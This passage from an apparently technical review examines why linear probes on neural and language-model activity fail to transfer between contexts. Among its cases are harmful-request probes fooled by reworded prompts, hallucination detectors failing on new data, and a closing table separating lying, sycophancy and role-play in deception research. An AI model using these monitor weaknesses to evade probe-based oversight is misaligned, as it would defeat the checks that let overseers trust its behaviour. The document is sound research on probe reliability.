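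The paper's conclusion about cycling may well be right, but the evidence for orthogonal subspaces comes from comparing the subspaces, and the decoders' failure adds little to it. It would also be hard to tell whether the two subspaces belong to one larger curve, because no movement lies halfway between pedalling forwards and pedalling backwards. Pedalling speed does have intermediate values, and activity at different speeds forms a tube in at least seven dimensions, with speed changing along its length.

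The same paper reports a test with force, which is easier to control. A monkey pushed on a fixed handle, and the researchers trained two decoders on fast and slow ramps that covered the full range of force. One decoder was linear, and the other matched new activity to stored sequences of neural states. When force rose and fell once every four seconds, both decoders did almost as well as if they had been trained on every condition. At three cycles per second, both did poorly, although the forces were still within the trained range.

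The matching decoder also calculates how probable the recorded spikes are, given the best match. For the slow cycles, these probabilities were similar to those for the ramps. The fast cycles also had a second group of moments when the spikes were unusually improbable. This check needs no force measurements, so researchers could use a similar one to detect whether activity during a probe has moved away from the training data. It would not identify the cause, since a simple offset also moves activity away from those data.

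Ma and colleagues, who fitted local linear decoders to clusters of activity, also tested whether a more flexible decoder extends to a new task. On data from all six tasks, R squared for the two monkeys was 0.48 and 0.53 with a single linear decoder, 0.57 for both with two local ones, and 0.68 and 0.63 with a recurrent neural network. But when they left one task out of training, all three kinds of decoder failed on it, so even the network, which fitted the known tasks best, had not learned a rule that extended to a new one.

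The choice of analysis also affected whether the tasks looked separate in that study. When the researchers reduced the recordings to 12 dimensions with a linear method, power grasps in the laboratory and in the monkey's cage shared clusters. With a nonlinear method, the power grasps in the cage formed their own cluster.

### Counts and digits in language models

Language models also have curved codes, and a high linear probe score can hide the curvature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model tracks how many characters have appeared since the last line break. A linear probe predicted this count with an R squared of 0.985, but that score doesn't establish that the code is straight. A linear probe can read angles along a half circle with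 an R squared of 0.986, even though the code's direction at one end is the reverse of its direction at the other.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. They also trained a classifier with a separate weight vector for each count. The weight vectors for neighbouring counts were similar, but as the counts got further apart, the cosines between their vectors became negative and then positive again. Someone who compared only two distant counts could find almost any relation between them, even though both lie on the same curve.

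Such a curve is useful to a model because it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in only six dimensions, without very large activity. Fitting 150 counts on one line would require either very large activity or steps too small to tell apart, and giving every count its own dimension would take up 150 dimensions.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that digits are arranged in a circle in a model's deeper layers. Probes designed for a circle could recover the first digit of the model's answer to an arithmetic problem, while simple linear probes did poorly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) also argues against a linear code for numbers. It tests sine-wave probes on numbers absent from the probes' training data, which is a harder test than fitting a wave to known numbers.

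In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how many words were in a list. Probes trained on lists of 3 to 15 words recovered the count in 92% to 98% of cases, more often than the models answered correctly. But a probe trained only on lists of 3 to 10 words never gave the right count for lists of 11 to 15. Its average prediction was about 9.9 for each of these lengths. A constant offset cannot explain this, because the predictions would still have risen with the count.

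When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on every length except one, it identified the missing length correctly more than 70% of the time, for each missing length from 11 to 14. They concluded that the count can be read linearly within the training range but no single direction extends beyond it indefinitely. That seems right, though the test doesn't rule out one code for short lists and another for long ones. With 13 left out, the training data still included 11, 12, 14 and 15, so the probe could have learned a code used only for long lists. Leaving out a block that spans the boundary between short and long lists, such as 9 to 12, would be a stricter test.

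### When there may be no curve to follow

A probe can also fail on a new range because the model has no continuous code for the variable. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) raised this possibility in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a study of Meta's Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity at the place's name. If a model represented only which country a place was in, a probe could still do well by learning a latitude and longitude for each country. But it would have no basis for predicting the coordinates of places in a country missing from its training data.

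They therefore left out one country at a time. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself, which is 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest model, leaving out the target's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. For the dates of historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference (0.115 and 0.119). Leaving out one country or century usually leaves its neighbours in the training data, so this often tests interpolation.

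Later work gives more reason to doubt that a detailed map exists. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared language models with static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears with. Llama 2 did considerably better overall, but mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Neither kind of representation ordered places well within a country or people well within a century. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the probes' R squared for places in the world and the United States. The probes still recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained, so their accuracy did not come from the names alone. For New York, however, the scores are consistent with either a map of the city or clues in the names.

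### How to distinguish a curve from separate codes

The most informative data come from between the two ranges. On the circle, code directions 30 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.87, and those 60 degrees apart have one of 0.5. A probe trained near 0 degrees should therefore do fairly well at 30, worse at 60 and no better than chance at 90. If the system switched between two codes, transfer would drop suddenly at the switch. However, a gradual decline does not rule out two codes. If the system used one for half of the examples at 45 degrees and the other for the rest, the average direction would also lie halfway between them. The researcher should therefore check whether individual examples lie along the curve or fall into two groups.

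If the ranges partly overlap, the researcher can train and test only on the values that the contexts share. Good transfer would mean that the original failure came from the difference in range. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because the same values can still come with different activity, as in the cycling and force experiments. The researcher can then measure how far each test vector from B is from its nearest neighbours in A's training data, and compare these distances with those for new examples from A. If B's distances are much larger, the probe is still extrapolating.

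Another option is to replace the linear probe with a more flexible map. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that one linear probe may not be enough for numbers in real scientific papers, although it worked on simple synthetic text. It suggests trying a small neural network, or several linear probes that look at different subspaces. Either might predict well in both contexts, but that would be weak evidence of a shared code. If the activity differs enough between contexts to identify them, a flexible map can apply one rule to A and an unrelated rule to B. A neural network can learn to do this in training, and Ma and colleagues' local decoders are designed to do it.

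The map therefore has to predict intermediate data that it was not trained on. On the circle, even a linear probe trained only on angles from 0 to 20 and from 70 to 90 degrees predicts all the angles in between to within about one degree. Suppose instead that a system used one unit for angles up to 20 degrees, another for angles above 70 and a third for those in between. A flexible map could fit both ends equally well, but it would get the middle wrong because it would have learned nothing about how the third unit varies.

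If a map trained only on the two ends also works in the middle, that is good evidence of a continuous code, particularly if the gap is wide and the map has few adjustable parameters. Failure is weaker evidence of separation, because a neural network may connect the ends along the wrong path. After a failure, the researcher can add a few intermediate examples to the training data and test on the rest. If those few are enough to predict the others, the code is probably continuous and the first map took the wrong path.

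## How noise and limited data shape a probe's weights

A probe can also fail to transfer when the code is straight and both contexts have the same average activity, gain and range. Noise and limited data tilt the probe's weights away from the code direction, so weights that work well in one context can work poorly in another that encodes the variable in the same way.

### Weights that cancel noise

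Suppose one sensor records a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, although it records none of the brain signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to distinguish filters, which are weights that extract a signal, from patterns, which describe how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A probe's read-out weights are a filter, and the code direction is a pattern.

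If the noise is normally distributed and has the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, the best linear classifier has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activity vectors of the two classes. Their difference lies along the code direction. Multiplying it by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight on noisy directions and adds weight to units that help cancel noise elsewhere. The result points along the code direction only in special cases, such as when every unit has the same amount of noise and the noise is uncorrelated.

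For example, a context A might have two units, each with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.8. The first unit is 2 higher for true statements than for false ones, and the second is the same for both. The code direction is (1, 0), but the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit removes the noise the two share, which lowers the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.6 and raises accuracy from 84% to 95%.

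A probe can even give an uninformative unit more weight than an informative one. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best weights are proportional to (1, 2).

Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activity recovers the code direction. With the noise covariance from A, (1, −0.8) becomes (0.36, 0), which again points along the first unit. Haufe and colleagues tested this conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 examples each. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 for ordinary logistic regression, and 0.65 or 0.76 with a penalty on large weights. After conversion, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. The probes also put large weights on one group of channels that carried no signal. They did this consistently across datasets, so a significance test on the weights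 would not have revealed the mistake.

The same distinction matters in artificial networks. Researchers often represent a concept by a direction in a network's activity, called a "concept activation vector". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that most researchers still take this direction from a classifier's weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) warns that unrelated features in the training data can change the direction of such a vector.

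### Transfer to a context with different noise

In another context, B, the noise in the two units is uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are again 2 apart, so a probe trained in B has an AUROC of 0.92. The table shows how well two probes from A separate the classes in B for four possible code directions. One probe uses the fitted weights (1, −0.8), and the other uses A's class difference (1, 0).

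| Code direction in B | Angle from A's code direction | AUROC, fitted weights | AUROC, class difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| (0.8, 1) | 51° | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| (0.17, 0.98) | 80° | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| (0, −1) | 90° | 0.81 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the fitted probe scores exactly at chance, although the code directions are only 51 degrees apart, because its weights are orthogonal to B's code direction. In the third row, it scores well below chance, although A's code direction still has a positive cosine with B's. A score below chance, such as the 0.32 in the hippocampus study, therefore does not prove that the axis is inverted. In the last row, the code directions are orthogonal, but the fitted probe transfers well because it placed weight on the second unit to cancel noise.

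If A and B have the same code direction u, the weights from A are proportional to Σ_A⁻¹u. Their alignment with the code in B is then u·Σ_A⁻¹u, which is positive whenever the noise varies at least a little in every direction. If the noise is also normally distributed and the weights are well estimated, the expected AUROC in B is above the chance level of 0.5.

The AUROC of a transferred probe can be very close to 0.5 even when A and B have the same code direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0), but the noise in B's second unit has a standard deviation of 10. A probe trained in B almost ignores that unit and has an AUROC of 0.92. The probe from A still subtracts 0.8 times the second unit, which adds a lot of noise in B, so its AUROC there is only 0.57. With 50 test examples per class, the standard error near chance is about 0.06, so a researcher could easily mistake this result for no transfer.

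Haufe and colleagues point out that a known pattern can be combined with the covariance of new data to give new weights. To test for the problem directly, a researcher can multiply the class difference from A by the inverse of B's noise covariance and try the resulting weights in B. In the last example, the weights would be (1, 0) and AUROC would return to 0.92. But estimating a covariance matrix for thousands of units takes a lot of data, so if the new weights fail, it may only mean that the estimate was poor.

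### Transfer that works in one direction only

If A's code direction is orthogonal to B's, probes that point along those directions fail to transfer both from A to B and from B to A. Orthogonality alone therefore cannot explain transfer that works one way but not the other.

The two-unit example shows one reason transfer can differ by direction. When B's code direction is (0.8, 1), the probe fitted in A has an AUROC of 0.50 in B. But B's noise is uncorrelated, so a probe trained in B has weights along (0.8, 1), and its AUROC in A is 0.75.

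Asymmetry can also arise without any noise correlations. Suppose the noise is uncorrelated and equal across units, and each probe points along its own context's class difference. With D for the distance between the class averages, σ for the noise standard deviation and θ for the angle between the code directions, the earlier formula for the SNR reduces to

SNR from A to B = D_B cos θ / σ_B

SNR from B to A = D_A cos θ / σ_A

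The angle affects both directions equally, so the whole difference between them comes from how easy each test context is to read.

When training data are limited, noise in the training context also lowers a probe's performance, but noise in the test context lowers it more. Suppose contexts A and B share an identical code across 100 units, with a class distance of 3, and each probe is trained on 50 examples per class. The noise is 3 in A and 1 in B. A class-difference probe trained in A has an expected AUROC of about 0.83 in B, while one trained in B has about 0.72 in A. The probe trained in A reaches only 0.62 on new examples from A, so the probe transferred from B does better there.

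*Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) shows with simulated brain scans that a difference in noise alone can make transfer better in one direction than the other. Each scan had 900 voxels, 392 of which responded differently to two conditions, and each dataset had 16 trials per condition. The two datasets had the same underlying patterns and differed only in noise. Two common linear classifiers were both more accurate when trained on the noisier dataset and tested on the cleaner one than the other way around. When the ratio of average signal to noise was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other, accuracy in the two directions differed by more than 10%.

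They compare this with an experiment by Eger and colleagues (2009), in which a classifier trained on brain activity for digits could distinguish numbers shown as dots, but one trained on dots failed on digits. Eger and colleagues took this asymmetry to support a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to numbers of dots also respond to digits. The simulations produce an asymmetry when one dataset's informative voxels are a subset of the other's, even with equal noise. But a dataset with a fifth as many informative voxels also has a class distance only 45% as large. By the formula above, this is again a difference in SNR, so the asymmetry is weak evidence for their model unless the researcher has matched how easily the two contexts can be read.

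Such asymmetries can arise without a difference in SNR, so Sandhaeger and Siegel's claim that the asymmetries simply reflect SNR differences is too strong as a general rule. In the two-unit example, raising B's gain until B is as easy to read as A leaves the two transfer scores at 0.50 and 0.75, because the noise correlation in A causes the asymmetry.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting both directions and basing conclusions about similarity on the better one. This makes sense when the aim is to detect a shared code, since the other direction may be worse only because its test set is noisy. However, choosing the better of two tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, can raise the overall rate to almost 10% if the tests are independent, so the significance threshold needs correcting.

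Some papers use "asymmetric" differently. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) uses "structurally asymmetric" to compare the transfer of correctness probes across different pairs of domains, rather than the two directions within a pair. Transfer was better between finance and medicine (AUROC 0.80 to 0.96) than between either of them and transport (0.52 to 0.74).

### What the training data leave undetermined

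If activity in A never varies along some direction, the training data don't determine the probe's weight along it. Adding any amount of that direction to the weights changes every score in A by the same constant, which the intercept can offset. But if activity in B does vary along that direction, the weight affects how the probe's scores vary in B. A penalty on large weights usually sets this weight to zero, and the probe then misses any part of B's code that lies along that direction.

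Directions that vary little in A cause a different problem. They can get large weights, because the formula for the best weights divides by the noise variance. Suppose two units are equally informative in A, but the first has a class difference of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, while the second has a class difference of 0.02 and a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The second unit gets a weight 100 times as large. If its noise standard deviation rises to 1 in B and nothing else changes, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.51.

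Probes on language models rely on directions in which activity varies little. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to detect tokens that a model predicts worse than its confidence suggests. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the ten directions in which activity varied most accounted for only 3.7% of the probe's direction.

Regularisation also changes the weights. With a squared penalty of strength λ, the formula becomes

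w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the weights turn from the noise-cancelling solution towards the plain class difference. In the two-unit example, with B's code direction at (0.8, 1), the penalty has a small effect in A and a large one in B:

| Penalty | Weights | AUROC in A | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| λ = 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.98 | 0.66 |
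| Very strong | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Researchers usually choose λ by accuracy on held-out data from A, where the first two rows are almost the same. The same dataset can therefore lead to a report of either no transfer or moderate transfer, depending on a setting few readers would notice. But if B had the same code direction and noise as A, a stronger penalty would lower the AUROC in B as well as in A.

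Sampling error can also make two probes' weights differ. Suppose a language model has 4,096 units with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the class averages are 3 apart. A researcher estimates the class difference from 200 examples per class and uses it as the probe. The error in each entry is small, but across all 4,096 entries the errors form a vector about twice as long as the true difference. The probe has an expected AUROC of 0.82 on new examples. A second probe, trained on another 400 examples from the same context, would do equally well, but the cosine between the two weight vectors would be only about 0.18. With ten times as much data, the AUROC would be 0.96 and the cosine 0.69. A low cosine between probes from different contexts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between probes from two samples of one context.

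Real probes can need far more data than this. Carmichael scored probes on a Qwen model with 896 units by the rank correlation between the probe's output and the model's prediction error, after controlling for the model's confidence and the size of its activity vector. The score stayed at about 0.15 for training sets of up to 450 tokens per unit, or about 400,000 tokens, then rose to 0.215 at 600 tokens per unit and 0.248 at 1,000. At the smallest training set, probes with different random starting points agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so agreement between repeated runs on the same data does not show that the data are sufficient.

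### Redundant copies and sparse probes

A network may carry the same signal in many units. If two units are exact copies of each other in A, a probe can put all its weight on the first, put it all on the second, or split it between them, and its scores in A will be the same. If only the first unit carries the signal in B, a probe that uses only the first will transfer, while one that uses only the second will fail completely.

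This problem is especially visible in sparse probes. Their training adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of units. The network does not necessarily store the variable in those units, yet Azizian and colleagues cite nearly disjoint lists for different tasks as evidence of separate truth directions.

An example with two units shows why such lists are unstable. Suppose both units and the target are scaled to a variance of 1, and training minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The units have a correlation of 0.99, and in one sample their correlations with the target are 0.60 and 0.59. With λ at 0.1, the first unit gets a weight of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The second unit's remaining correlation with the target is then 0.59 − 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.095, which is below the penalty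 of 0.10, so its weight is zero.

In another sample from the same context, the second unit might have a correlation of 0.60 and the first 0.59, so the second would get all the weight. With 200 examples, a difference of 0.01 is about one standard error, so which unit the probe selects is close to random. The two probes would have no units in common, but their outputs would correlate at 0.99.

With more copies, probes often select lists of units that don't overlap. Suppose a variable depends on five signals, each present in ten nearly identical units, and training picks one unit from each group almost at random. Probes trained on two samples of the same dataset would then have no selected units in common about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

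The sparsity of the weights is also a poor guide to the sparsity of the code. Haufe and colleagues note that a sparse filter may extract a signal present in many channels, and a filter with many non-zero weights may extract a signal present in only one. They suggest applying the sparsity penalty to the estimated pattern instead of the weights when a researcher has reason to think that few units carry the signal.

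Any claim based on disjoint lists therefore needs a split-half control. The researcher divides the data from A into random halves, trains a sparse probe on each with the same penalty, and counts the units the two probes share. This is repeated for many splits, and then for B. The probes used to compare A with B should be trained on sets the same size as those halves, because smaller samples give less stable lists. If probes trained on two halves of A share few units, a lack of overlap between A and B doesn't show that the representations are separate. Even if the overlap is clearly lower between A and B than within each, this may only mean that the noise correlations changed which copies were selected.

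### A signal that probes failed to learn

A variable can also look absent from a context because a probe failed to learn it. Carmichael trained probes for prediction error on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on C4, a large set of web pages. The table gives the scores, again after controlling for the model's confidence and the size of its activity vector.

| Model | WikiText probe on WikiText | WikiText probe on C4 | C4 probe on C4 |
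|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.190 | −0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.191 | −0.029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.155 | −0.010 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.047 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.223 |

Probes trained on WikiText found a linearly readable signal of prediction error in the models' activity on web text from C4. They scored between 0.151 and 0.192 there for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, whose signal was weak on WikiText too. Probes trained on C4 itself mostly missed the signal. On C4, they scored slightly below zero for five of the seven models and barely above zero for Gemma, and clearly worked only for Phi-3 Mini. A researcher who trained probes only on C4 would probably conclude, wrongly, that most of these models carry no such signal on web text.

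Carmichael suggests that C4 gives noisier labels than WikiText because it is more varied, but did not test this. The explanation is plausible because noisy labels greatly increase how much data a probe needs. If 30% of the labels in two equally common classes are wrong at random, the measured difference between the classes shrinks to 40% of its true size, and a researcher needs about six times as many examples to estimate its direction equally well. The C4 probes were trained on the same number of tokens as the WikiText probes. Training them on several times more C4 text would show whether they had too little data or whether something else about C4 distorted their weights.

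## Shortcut cues and labels that change meaning

Even with unlimited training data and well-behaved noise, a probe can miss a code that two contexts share. If another feature correlates with the variable in context A, the best weights for A will also rely on that feature, which may be useless or misleading in context B. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of an image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. If it learns to tell the animals apart by the ground they stand on, it will label a cow on sand as a camel.

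### A cue found only in the training context

Suppose one unit carries the variable the same way in both contexts, with a distance of 2 between the class averages. In context A, a second unit carries a shortcut cue, such as statement length, with a distance of 6. The noise in each unit is independent with a standard deviation of 1, so the SNR is 2 for the shared signal and 6 for the cue. The best weights in A are therefore proportional to (2, 6).

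If c is the distance between the classes on the second unit in B, the probe's SNR there is

SNR = (2 × 2 + 6c) / √(2² + 6²)

| Cue in B (c) | AUROC of the probe from A |
|---|---|
| 6, as in A | above 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.67 |
| −0.67 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.41 |
| −6 | below 0.01 |

A probe trained in B, where the cue is uninformative, has an AUROC of 0.92 there. The probe trained in A gets 0.67 in B, although the first unit works exactly as before. Reversing the cue at one-ninth of its strength in A is enough to reduce the A-trained probe to chance.

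More data from A would not help, because these weights are already the best for A. A penalty on large weights would not help either, because it shrinks both weights in the same proportion when the noise is equal. Comparing the class differences would also mislead, because (2, 6) in A and (2, 0) in B are 72 degrees apart.

Changing the training examples does help. If the researcher selects statements from A so that true and false ones have the same length, length no longer predicts the label, and the AUROC in B returns to 0.92. Training on equal numbers of examples from A and B gives weights of about (2, 0.9) and an AUROC of 0.90 in B.

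Probes for harmful requests seem to rely on cues of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families of models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the models' activity, was usually more than 95% accurate.

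They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. However, GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resembled the original words, which weakens this evidence a little. One example in the instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes", which a model might process as a misspelt request about laundering. Rephrasing could remove that resemblance as well as the sentence pattern.

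When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The probes' failure is therefore poor evidence that the models cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. However, a model might work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, so the activity used by the probes might not contain the answer. Training new probes with the rewritten prompts among the harmless examples would test this.

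Hallucination detectors have a similar problem. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the leading methods' scores on the RAGTruth benchmark came largely from a spurious correlation in the data. After they controlled for it, those methods did no better than supervised linear probes, and every method performed close to chance on new kinds of data.

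### Scores below chance

A cue that loses its meaning can only move a probe's score towards chance. For the score to fall below chance, the direction the probe learned must be systematically related to the labels in B with the opposite sign. Orthogonal code directions alone do not produce this reversal, because a probe that points along A's code direction would then score at chance in B. A score well below 0.5 is therefore evidence against the activity in B being unrelated to what the probe learned. For example, reversing the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.28 gives an AUROC of 0.72.

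The researcher first has to rule out chance variation. With 50 test examples per class, the 0.41 in the table is only about 1.5 standard errors below 0.5, while with 200 per class it is about three. Accuracy is also a poor guide when the classes are unequal in size. Some of Wang and colleagues' probes scored 0% to 2% accuracy on HarmBench, but that test set contained only harmful requests. The scores show only that almost every request fell below the threshold, which an offset could cause.

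The hippocampus study described earlier has a more convincing case. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. When tested on the prey the player was not chasing, the left–right classifier trained on the player's own position had an accuracy of only 0.32, and one trained on the chased prey had an accuracy of 0.26. The classes were balanced, so an offset could have lowered accuracy to 0.5 but not below it.

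The reversal between the maps for the player and the unchased prey concerns the left–right axis that the classifier learned. Chericoni and colleagues go too far when they describe the maps as a whole as reversed, "much like photographic negatives". On their measure of similarity between two maps of the same neuron, opposite maps score below zero, but the average for the player and the unchased prey was 0.04.

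A shortcut cue could also contribute to such a reversal, as could noise-cancelling weights. All the maps come from the same recordings, sorted by different positions. Suppose the neurons responded only to the player's position, and the player was on the opposite side of the screen from the unchased prey 70% of the time. When that prey was on the left, average activity would be a mix of 30% "player left" activity and 70% "player right" activity. The left–right difference for the prey would then be −0.4 times the difference for the player, so the classifier would swap left and right for the prey even though the neurons did not encode it.

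The neurons probably do encode the unchased prey's position. In statistical models that Chericoni and colleagues designed to separate overlapping influences, 19% of neurons tracked the unchased prey. But the classifier used average firing rates for each part of the screen, which still mix those influences. Repeating the test on a set of moments in which the player is on the prey's side as often as on the opposite side would show how much of the reversal remains.

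### Negated statements

The best-known reversal in language models involves the word "not". Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a model's activity, and found that these probes worked on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, accuracy was 81–83% on statements about scientific facts and 37–41% on negated ones. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56% with negation.

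Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in slightly more general ones. They listed many candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

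A method that uses no truth labels had trouble with negation too. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the outputs to sum to one, and the second requires one of them to be near zero. A probe can satisfy both by giving 1 to every statement without a negation and 0 to every statement with one. Levinstein and Herrmann got roughly this result when they tried the method. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for the original statements and 0.04 for the negated ones, and accuracy on truth was 55%. They had subtracted each group's average activity and divided by the group's standard deviation, which should have hidden the negation but did not.

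In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They found a two-dimensional subspace in which true and false statements separate. One direction, t_G, separates them whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, t_P, the separation flips for negated statements. Let y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The part of the activity that depends on truth is then

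y (a t_G + p b t_P)

where a and b are the strengths of the two components. The code direction is a t_G + b t_P for affirmative statements and a t_G − b t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P have length one and are at right angles, the cosine between the two code directions is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

A probe along the affirmative code direction does better than chance on negated statements if a is larger than b, and worse than chance if b is larger. If they are equal, the two code directions are orthogonal and transfer is exactly at chance, even though both contexts share t_G. Suppose the classes are six standard deviations apart in each context. Along t_G they would be 4.2 standard deviations apart in both, so a probe in that direction would have an AUROC above 0.99, while the affirmative probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements. Orthogonal code directions therefore would not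 show that the contexts lack a shared truth direction.

Later work found that the balance between a and b changes as a model processes a statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero on negated statements, while those from the middle layers transferred well.

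Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.09. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. Treating these shares as a² and b² gives a cosine of about −0.6 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12, consistent with the reversal and recovery. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how models represent truth.

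They say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity (whether a statement contains a negation), but this cannot be quite right, because every training statement was affirmative and a feature that never varies cannot help a probe. A better candidate is whether the city and country belong together, which in affirmative statements is the same as being true. "The city of Boston is not in Australia" is true even though the names do not belong together. A probe that detects this match would be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one, like the shortcut cue that reverses completely in the table above.

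*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a mechanism that fits this explanation. When a prompt contains a negation, models suppress the answer they would have given without it and promote alternatives, but this correction is sometimes too weak. If models evaluate statements in a similar way, the match between the names would appear before the effect of "not".

The choice of layer cannot explain everything, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann took activity from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the middle. The model may matter more in their case. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.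 Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in weaker models, not in the probes.

Their test is lenient because it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong near that layer in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from measuring them at different stages of processing.

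It is also uncertain what t_G represents. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger agreed that it might be a combination of other features rather than a basic feature of the model. As the main evidence that t_G is more than a shortcut, Bürger points out that it works on new topics, new types of statement and realistic scenarios in which the model generates lies. These results make many shortcut cues unlikely, but a direction that tracked a cue common to all those tests would also pass them.

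### When the label changes meaning

In the negation experiments, "true" means the same thing in both contexts. In research on deception it often does not. Literal falsehood, lying, sycophantic agreement (telling users what they want to hear) and role-play overlap, but they are different variables:

| Statement | Literally false | Contradicts what the model represents as true | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
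| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| True but misleading answer | No | No | Yes |
| False line in a role-play the user requested | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong answer given to please the user | Yes | Yes, unless the user persuaded the model | Debatable |

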